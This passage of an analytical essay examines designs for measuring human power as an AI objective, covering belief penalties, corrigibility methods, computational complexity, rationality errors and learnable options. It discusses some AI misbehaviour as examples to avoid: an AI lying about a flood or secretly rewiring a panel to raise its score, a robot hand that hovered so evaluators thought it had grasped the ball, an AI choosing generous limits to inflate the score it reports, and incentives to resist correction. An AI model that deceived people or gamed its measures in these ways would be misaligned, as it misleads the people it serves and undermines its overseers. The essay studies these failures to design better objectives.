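Any formula that separates helping from manipulating is likely to conflict with some people's intuitions. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that our ordinary distinction between guidance and manipulation is incoherent because it rests on mistaken ideas about free will. Designers can still decide which changes in belief the measure should reward.

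The human power metric could penalise all false beliefs, score people as if they still believed what they did before the AI acted, or score them as if someone had told them the truth. The table shows how each change would affect what the AI gains. The flood lie is the one in the first version of the example.

| What the AI does | Unchanged metric | Penalty on false beliefs | Beliefs held fixed | Person told the truth |
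|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the panel to an uninformed person | score rises | score rises | no change | no change |
| Tells both neighbours the flood lie | score rises | rises only if the penalty is small | no change | no change |
| Rewires an informed person's panel in secret | score falls | score falls | score falls | no change |
| Rewires the panel and explains the new wiring | no change | no change | score falls | no change |

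Penalising false beliefs keeps the incentive to teach, but it also discourages some things people want, such as surprise parties and simplified explanations for children. If the penalty covers false beliefs the AI did not cause, the AI has a reason to correct people about everything, including matters they would rather not discuss.

Holding beliefs fixed removes any reward for persuasion. Carey and Everitt describe one such method, causal indifference, which evaluates the AI's actions as if an outside intervention had set the person's instruction. The AI then gains nothing by influencing the instruction, but it also has no incentive to inform the person properly. *Corrigibility Transformation* uses a related idea, scoring each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the AI had rejected any updates. The resulting systems accepted shutdown and new goals in navigation puzzles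 and coding tests while still performing well. A fixed reference point can therefore remove an incentive to resist correction, though the tests did not involve people's beliefs.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) assumes a fixed response to advice. A person follows an AI's advice some fraction of the time and otherwise follows a plan that does not depend on it. Their power is the value they can guarantee whatever the advice is. In the simplest example, the person's own choice is worth 1 and bad advice leads to a choice worth 0, so someone who follows advice a fifth of the time is guaranteed 0.8 on average. Neither flattery nor good teaching can raise this score. Oberman acknowledges that the model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who hears a recommended turn, infers that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route.

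Fixed beliefs also go out of date. Suppose an AI changes the code on a door after a burglary and tells the owner the new one. The method calculates the score as if the owner would still type the old code, so the AI loses credit for a sensible precaution. The method must also hold everyone's beliefs fixed. If it fixed only Ana's beliefs while Ben believed the flood lie, Ana's predicted chance of a dry house would rise from 55 to 85 per cent.

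Scoring people as if they knew the truth removes the reward for lies and false confidence. But it also gives the uninformed person at the panel 3 bits from the start, so the AI has no reason to explain the wiring, and the measure again ignores what people know. There may also be no settled truth to assume. In the second flood example, whether Ben will go to the bank depends on what he expects Ana to do. Collman considered a similar change to non-obstruction, which would compare what people could achieve with the AI to what they could achieve without it if they knew everything it knew. He later doubted this change, because assuming that people are so well informed can cause serious problems when they are not.

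A designer could instead have the AI predict each person's chance of achieving each goal twice, once with their present beliefs and once as if they and everyone around them knew the truth, and use the lower figure. The uninformed person's capability would then stay at one in eight until the AI explained the panel, and the flood lie would earn no reward because the lower figure would still be 55 per cent. The AI would also get no credit for encouraging the student who would give up if they knew the odds, even if the student would later have been glad of it. This combination is untested, and it requires the AI to predict how people would act on information they have never had.

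## What would a knowledge-sensitive measure cost?

An option measure that depends on what people know needs more computation and more information about people than the standard formulas do. It can also fail to protect options that nobody understands yet.

### Computing what a person can knowingly do

Checking what a fully informed agent can bring about is fairly quick. A program starts from the states in which the goal holds and works backwards, marking every state from which some action is sure to lead to a marked one. According to Jamroga and colleagues, the time this takes is proportional to the number of transitions in the model multiplied by the length of the formula being checked, so doubling the number of transitions only doubles the time.

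The method fails when the strategy must be uniform, meaning that it prescribes the same action in all states that look the same to the person. The program can no longer choose the action for each state separately, because choosing it for one state also fixes it for all the others that look the same. Someone who can tell 20 situations apart and has eight actions in each has 8²⁰ strategies, even without using memory. A computer that tested a billion strategies a second would need about 36 years to try them all.

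Cleverer methods avoid some of this work, but the problem is hard in general. For uniform strategies without memory, it is Δ₂ᵖ-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class Δ₂ᵖ. A program could solve any problem in this class in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find, such as timetabling. Polynomial time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

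These results assume that the model lists every state. Designers usually describe a system by its variables instead, and each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states. A house described by 300 such variables would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For compact descriptions like this, He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* that checking uniform strategies without memory is P^NEXP-complete, correcting an earlier and slightly lower classification. This class contains the problems that a program could solve in polynomial time if it had instant answers to puzzles whose solutions can be exponentially long. Without those answers, some of these problems cannot be solved in polynomial time.

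Even if we assume people have full information, checking what they are able to do can take exponential time when the system is described compactly.

### What memory and chance add

A person who searches the panel by pressing its buttons repeatedly needs to remember what happened. To check what such a person can achieve, a program can replace each state with the set of states the person might be in, given everything they have seen. A model with n states has up to 2ⁿ such sets. According to *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007), checking whether a player can reach a goal takes polynomial time if the player sees everything and exponential time, in the worst case, if they don't. Each new button a person tries on the panel reveals one connection, so with eight buttons they could be in any of 1,119,169 states of knowledge.

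If two people work together, remember everything and see different things, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning no program can give the right answer in every case. Researchers had repeated this result for years before Dima and Ţiplea (2011) published a proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*.

Their proof builds a game around a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape. Two agents must avoid an error state for ever. Each agent must act the same way after any two histories it can't tell apart, and because the two agents see different things, this requirement links every cell of the tape to its neighbours. The agents can avoid the error only by acting out the machine's computation correctly, and they can do so for ever only if the machine never stops. No program can always determine whether a Turing machine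 will stop, so no program can always determine whether the agents have a strategy that avoids the error.

This proof applies only to coalitions. *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2017) explains that the problem is decidable if all members of the coalition have the same information, or if they can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as the next. A single person always meets this condition. An AI could therefore check each member of a family separately, but might be unable to check what the family could do together. A fixed time limit also makes the problem decidable, because only finitely many plans fit within it.

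For one person, however, the problem becomes undecidable again when outcomes are uncertain. According to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), no program can always determine whether an agent with a partial view can reach a goal with more than a given probability. Even an approximate answer can be impossible to compute. A result in *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020) implies that no program can always distinguish a case where some plan succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time from one where every plan succeeds at most 1 per cent of the time.

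These last two results apply when the agent has unlimited time and delay is not penalized. Discounting avoids the problem in principle. With a discount factor of 0.99, reaching a goal after 1,000 steps is worth less than 0.00005, so a program can ignore everything later and still get very close to the right value, though it may still have far too many plans to compare.

### Faster answers that are sometimes inconclusive

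Jamroga and colleagues avoid the exact calculation by computing two easier ones. For the upper bound, they check whether the agent could succeed with full information. If it couldn't, it can't succeed with less. For the lower bound, they use a stricter test that only agents with a uniform strategy can pass, though some agents that have one will fail. If both tests give the same result, that result is exact. For one agent, each test takes time proportional to the size of the model.

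In the example of the coercer who wants people to vote a certain way, with three voters and 3,375 states, the exact method had not finished after 48 hours. The two bounds together took less than a fifth of a second, and they agreed. In simplified bridge endgames with up to 16 cards, the bounds agreed on every deal tested. But when the player did not notice cards until the end of each trick, they agreed on only 80 per cent of 12-card deals. The approximation was therefore least conclusive when the player was inattentive, as real people often are.

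A measure could instead count only plans simple enough for a person to follow. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2025) represents a plan as a short list of rules such as "if the battery is low, land". It limits the total length of the conditions to k symbols and the total cost of the actions to a budget b. Checking takes polynomial time if k and b are fixed in advance, but is Δ₂ᵖ-complete again if they can vary with the problem. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026) identifies the search through all the permitted plans, even with k fixed, as the main practical obstacle.

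The human power metric uses a human model to predict what the person would do, so it doesn't have to search for the person's best plan. Once it has that prediction, calculating the person's chance of attaining each goal is comparatively easy. The difficult part is the human model, especially if the person sees only part of the state. In that case, Heitzig and Potham make the person's behaviour depend on the full sequence of the person's observations. With ten possible observations at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible 20-step sequences.

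The predictions may not be unique either. Heitzig and Potham describe a person with one goal and only two possible states, for whom the equations can have three solutions, each predicting different behavior. If the person expects to keep choosing well, choosing well now is worth more, which makes them more likely to do it. If they expect to choose badly later, the reverse happens.

Their 2025 experiment was much simpler. One robot and one person shared a small grid, and a locked door kept the person out of part of it. In all five training runs, the robot fetched a key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that a program can compute and increase the metric in a small world, but not how the calculation would scale to a household.

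### How a wrong estimate of rationality changes the menu

The human model can also be wrong. In the menu example, a parameter β describes how strongly a person favours the right choice, and the AI offers about e^β − 1 choices when ζ is 2. Because β is in the exponent, a small error can greatly change the menu. Suppose a person's true β is 2, but the AI bases the menu on a different estimate:

| AI's estimate of β | Choices offered | Success rate the AI expects | Actual success rate | Actual human power |
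|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 73% | 88% | 0.63 bits |
| 2 | 6 | 60% | 60% | 1.09 bits |
| 3 | 19 | 53% | 29% | 0.69 bits |
| 4 | 54 | 51% | 12% | −0.31 bits |

An AI that underestimates the person offers too few choices, but the person usually gets the one they want from among them. An AI that overestimates the person by 2 offers 54 choices and leaves them worse off, by this measure, than if they had no choice at all, even though the AI calculates their power as about 3.8 bits. An AI that is unsure of β should therefore start with a short menu.

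The AI could notice its mistake when the person succeeds much less often than it predicted, but only if it knows what the person wanted. Someone who picks the fourth item on a list may have been careless or may have wanted something unusual. Heitzig and Potham designed their AI not to estimate people's current goals, so it can't tell which. It would have to ask people afterwards whether they got what they wanted, or run tests in which the goal is known.

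Heitzig and Potham suggest that β "might be estimated from observations", and cite a study that classified mental workload from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Workload may well affect how often people make mistakes, but few people would wear electrodes to help an assistant decide how long a menu should be.

### Finding out what people believe

Modelling a person's beliefs can help an AI even when the model is imperfect. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study people who give feedback on an AI's behaviour but may misunderstand what it did. In one real case, researchers were training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, but it sometimes only hovered in front of the ball. The evaluators approved because this looked like a grasp on video.

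They represent what a person cares about as a list of features, such as "the ball is grasped". Each feature ω has a value R(ω) to the person, an actual strength λ(ω) and a strength ε(ω) that the person believes it has:

True value = Σ λ(ω) R(ω)

Feedback = Σ ε(ω) R(ω)

Suppose grasping the ball is worth 1. The hand is only hovering, so λ is 0, but the evaluator believes the hand has grasped the ball, so ε is 1 and the feedback is 1. An AI that assumes the evaluator is right will learn that hovering is worth 1, while an AI that knows what the evaluator believes can correctly infer that grasping is worth 1 and hovering is worth 0.

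Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, since we don't have a list of the features people think in. They prove that a less exact model can be enough if it is flexible enough to represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows, and if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to reveal the value of each feature. An evaluator who never suspects that the hand has been damaged, for example, gives no feedback about damage. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but they have not tested this preliminary proposal.

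Their result is encouraging, but they interpret feedback that someone has already given. An option measure such as the human power metric requires predicting what a person would do to pursue each of many goals, most of which that person has never had.

Language models are an obvious tool for making such predictions, since they have learned from a lot of human writing. The low acceptance rate in the coding-assistant study doesn't show how well these models predict what people do, because people can reject even a well-predicted suggestion for many reasons. An AI also couldn't infer what someone believes about the rest of a program from a good prediction of their next line of code.

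To use a knowledge-sensitive measure, an AI has to find out what each person has seen, been told and forgotten, which physical measures don't require. In a household of four people and 30 objects, it would need 120 estimates to record where each person thinks each object is. To predict how they would coordinate, it might also need to know where each person thinks the others expect to find things, which adds another 360 estimates. A record of everyone's mistaken beliefs would also be very useful to anyone who wanted to deceive them, including an AI.

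Asking questions would be less intrusive than constant observation. With eight questions, the AI can find out what someone thinks each of the panel's buttons does, then check the answers against the wiring. It only has to ask before a choice that is hard to reverse, since people can correct most other mistakes by trying again.

### Options nobody understands yet

Even a perfect model of what people know leaves out what they have yet to discover. Suppose a cover on the panel hides a ninth button that opens a ninth door, and the informed person doesn't know about it. Their empowerment is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. If each door is a goal, their human power is only 3 bits, because they have no chance of opening the ninth door. If an AI removes the ninth button, their empowerment falls to 3 bits but their human power does not change. An AI that protected only their present power would remove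 the button for any small saving.

Something similar could happen to a whole society. In 1900, Arthur Evans began digging up clay tablets at Knossos, on Crete, in a script now called Linear B. Nobody could read them until Michael Ventris deciphered the script in 1952. A measure based on what people understood in 1900 would have assigned no value to the tablets' contents. The argument for quasi-option value, that it is worth keeping choices open because we will learn more, applies most strongly to things like these tablets.

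An AI that also values people's future power can give undiscovered options some indirect credit, because it can predict that someone will discover them. However, discounting makes this credit small. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an improvement that begins after 500 steps counts less than 1 per cent as much as the same improvement now. The AI also has to predict the discovery, which is hard before anyone has made it.

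The standard measures protect such options better, but not completely. Relative reachability penalises the loss of any state in the AI's model, whether or not people know about it. But it does not protect possibilities missing from that model either, unless they depend on something it already protects. It would also penalise destroying the tablets no more than destroying the same number of blank ones, as with the panel's manual.

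AI research could widen the gap between known and understood options. Heitzig and Potham note that if their robot does research and shares its findings, some may be useful only to the robot because people can't understand them. A measure of what people understand now would give those findings no value, even if people could use them after a few years of study.

### The child at the top of the stairs

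In an online debate about whether an AI should aim to empower people, one participant argued that the AI should calculate people's options using its own, better model of the world rather than their limited understanding. A small child doesn't understand that a fence at the top of the stairs prevents a fall, so an AI that used the child's understanding would count the fence only as a loss of options. The AI's own model would predict that the fence will prevent an injury that could take away many of the child's later options.

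Another participant had already objected that if the AI treats people as ideal reasoners, it will not predict the simple mistakes they need protection from. An ideal reasoner with a child's body would avoid falling, so its options differ from the child's. Suppose there are four rooms upstairs and four downstairs. For the ideal reasoner, the fence cuts the number of reachable rooms from eight to four, and empowerment from 3 bits to 2, with no benefit.

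Each argument is right about part of the calculation. The AI must use its own knowledge of what happens to someone who falls downstairs to recognize the danger, and a realistic prediction of what this child will do to recognize that the child is likely to fall. A measure can combine the two, as the single-press formula for the panel does.

This combination justifies the fence, but it would also let the AI brick up the stairs, because a toddler who can't use them safely loses little present power. In a few years the child will be able to use the stairs, and a brick wall is much harder to remove than a fence. The AI needs some way to count what the child will be able to do later.

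### Counting what a person could learn

One compromise is to count what a person could come to understand within a given time and with given help. For the human power metric with ζ at 2, this could be written:

Learnable power = max over h of log₂ Σ C(g | h)²

Here h is a course of help, such as a lesson or a manual, that must fit within the time limit. C(g | h) is the person's predicted chance of achieving goal g afterwards, and the sum is over all goals. With no time for help, the formula gives the person's present power. With unlimited time and help, it approaches the power of someone who knows everything.

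Suppose the uninformed person at the panel has a manual with one page for each button. Each page takes a minute to read and names the door that button opens. After reading two pages, the person can certainly open two of the doors and has a one in six chance of opening any particular one of the others. The table compares this with having no help and with having an expert who will answer one question.

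| Time before the single press | No help | Manual | Expert who answers one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 bits | −3 bits | −3 bits |
| 2 minutes | −3 bits | 1.12 bits | 3 bits |
| 4 minutes | −3 bits | 2.09 bits | 3 bits |
| 7 minutes | −3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |

The person, the panel and the wiring stay the same, but the score ranges from the uninformed person's to the informed person's, depending on the limits. The limits also determine what the AI will protect. With no time allowed, burning the manual doesn't lower the score. With seven minutes and no expert, burning it lowers the score by 6 bits. If there is an expert who stays, burning the manual doesn't lower the score.

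It also matters that the formula chooses one course of help before adding up the goals. If it chose the best help separately for each goal, it would always pick the page that describes the right button, and one minute with the manual would be enough for 3 bits, even though a real reader doesn't know which page that is. The standard measures have the same flaw, because they are calculated as if a person will find the right button.

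The expert in the last column creates another problem, because the person can open any door by asking about it but learns only one connection. If the AI itself counts as the expert, people can score highly without understanding anything, as long as it is there to answer. Heitzig and Potham suggest discouraging this dependence by making the AI assume a small chance that it will start to act at random, or even against people's interests. People who could manage without it would then score higher.

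Counting learnable options also weakens the AI's reason to teach. If the uninformed person already scores 3 bits because they could read the manual in seven minutes, reading it does not raise the score. A designer who wants the AI both to protect the manual and to explain the panel would have to score present and learnable power separately and decide how to weight them.

Finding the best way to help can itself be hard. Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026), in *I Would If I Could*, study a related problem in which a designer can give agents new actions. Two robots have to bring an oxygen tank to a patient, Bob, but one of them can only move left. They can reach Bob's room by moving left twice, across a warm balcony where the tank should not go. If that robot could also move right, they could get there directly in one step. Checking the effect of one such change takes polynomial time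 when agents see everything, but deciding whether any permitted set of changes would achieve a goal is NP-complete, roughly as hard as the timetabling puzzles mentioned earlier. Teaching a person is harder to model than giving a robot a new action, because the designer also has to predict what the person will learn.

A measure could count everything a person could work out with a certain amount of thinking, which might avoid the need to choose a course of help. *Computationally Feasible Strategies* (2023) defines ability similarly, as whether an agent could find a method that works within a given limit on computation. Checking this kind of ability is undecidable even for very restricted problems.

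### Who sets the time and the help

A time limit can exclude important options. Deciphering the Linear B tablets would have fallen outside a limit of 50 years, though not one of 60. A 16-year-old who wants to become a surgeon may need more than ten years of study and training. With a five-year limit, which no fact about the teenager justifies, an AI could close every medical school without reducing the teenager's score.

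A very long limit causes different problems. A participant in the same online debate pointed out that an AI that looks too far ahead may never let you spend your money, because money keeps options open. If the AI must preserve anything that somebody might learn to use within a century, it will have difficulty clearing a building site or throwing away old papers.

If the AI sets the limits, it can raise its score by choosing generous ones. It could assume that everyone has a patient tutor and ten free years, then report that people have many options. A company that wanted to demolish the storeroom that holds the tablets would instead want a limit too short for anyone to learn to read them. The people affected are better placed to choose, but they can't say how long they would need to understand something they have never heard of. A small child can't choose, so a parent or guardian would have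 to, and some would rather the child didn't learn certain things.

Designers could reduce the harm from a badly chosen limit by using different limits for different decisions. The AI could use a long limit to decide what it must not destroy and a short one to decide what to hand over now. It would then leave the stairs in place and keep the fence up until the child could climb safely. People lose little when a fence is enough. But the choice of limit matters again when the AI can't keep an option open without giving up something else, such as when a hospital needs the land under an unexplored ruin.
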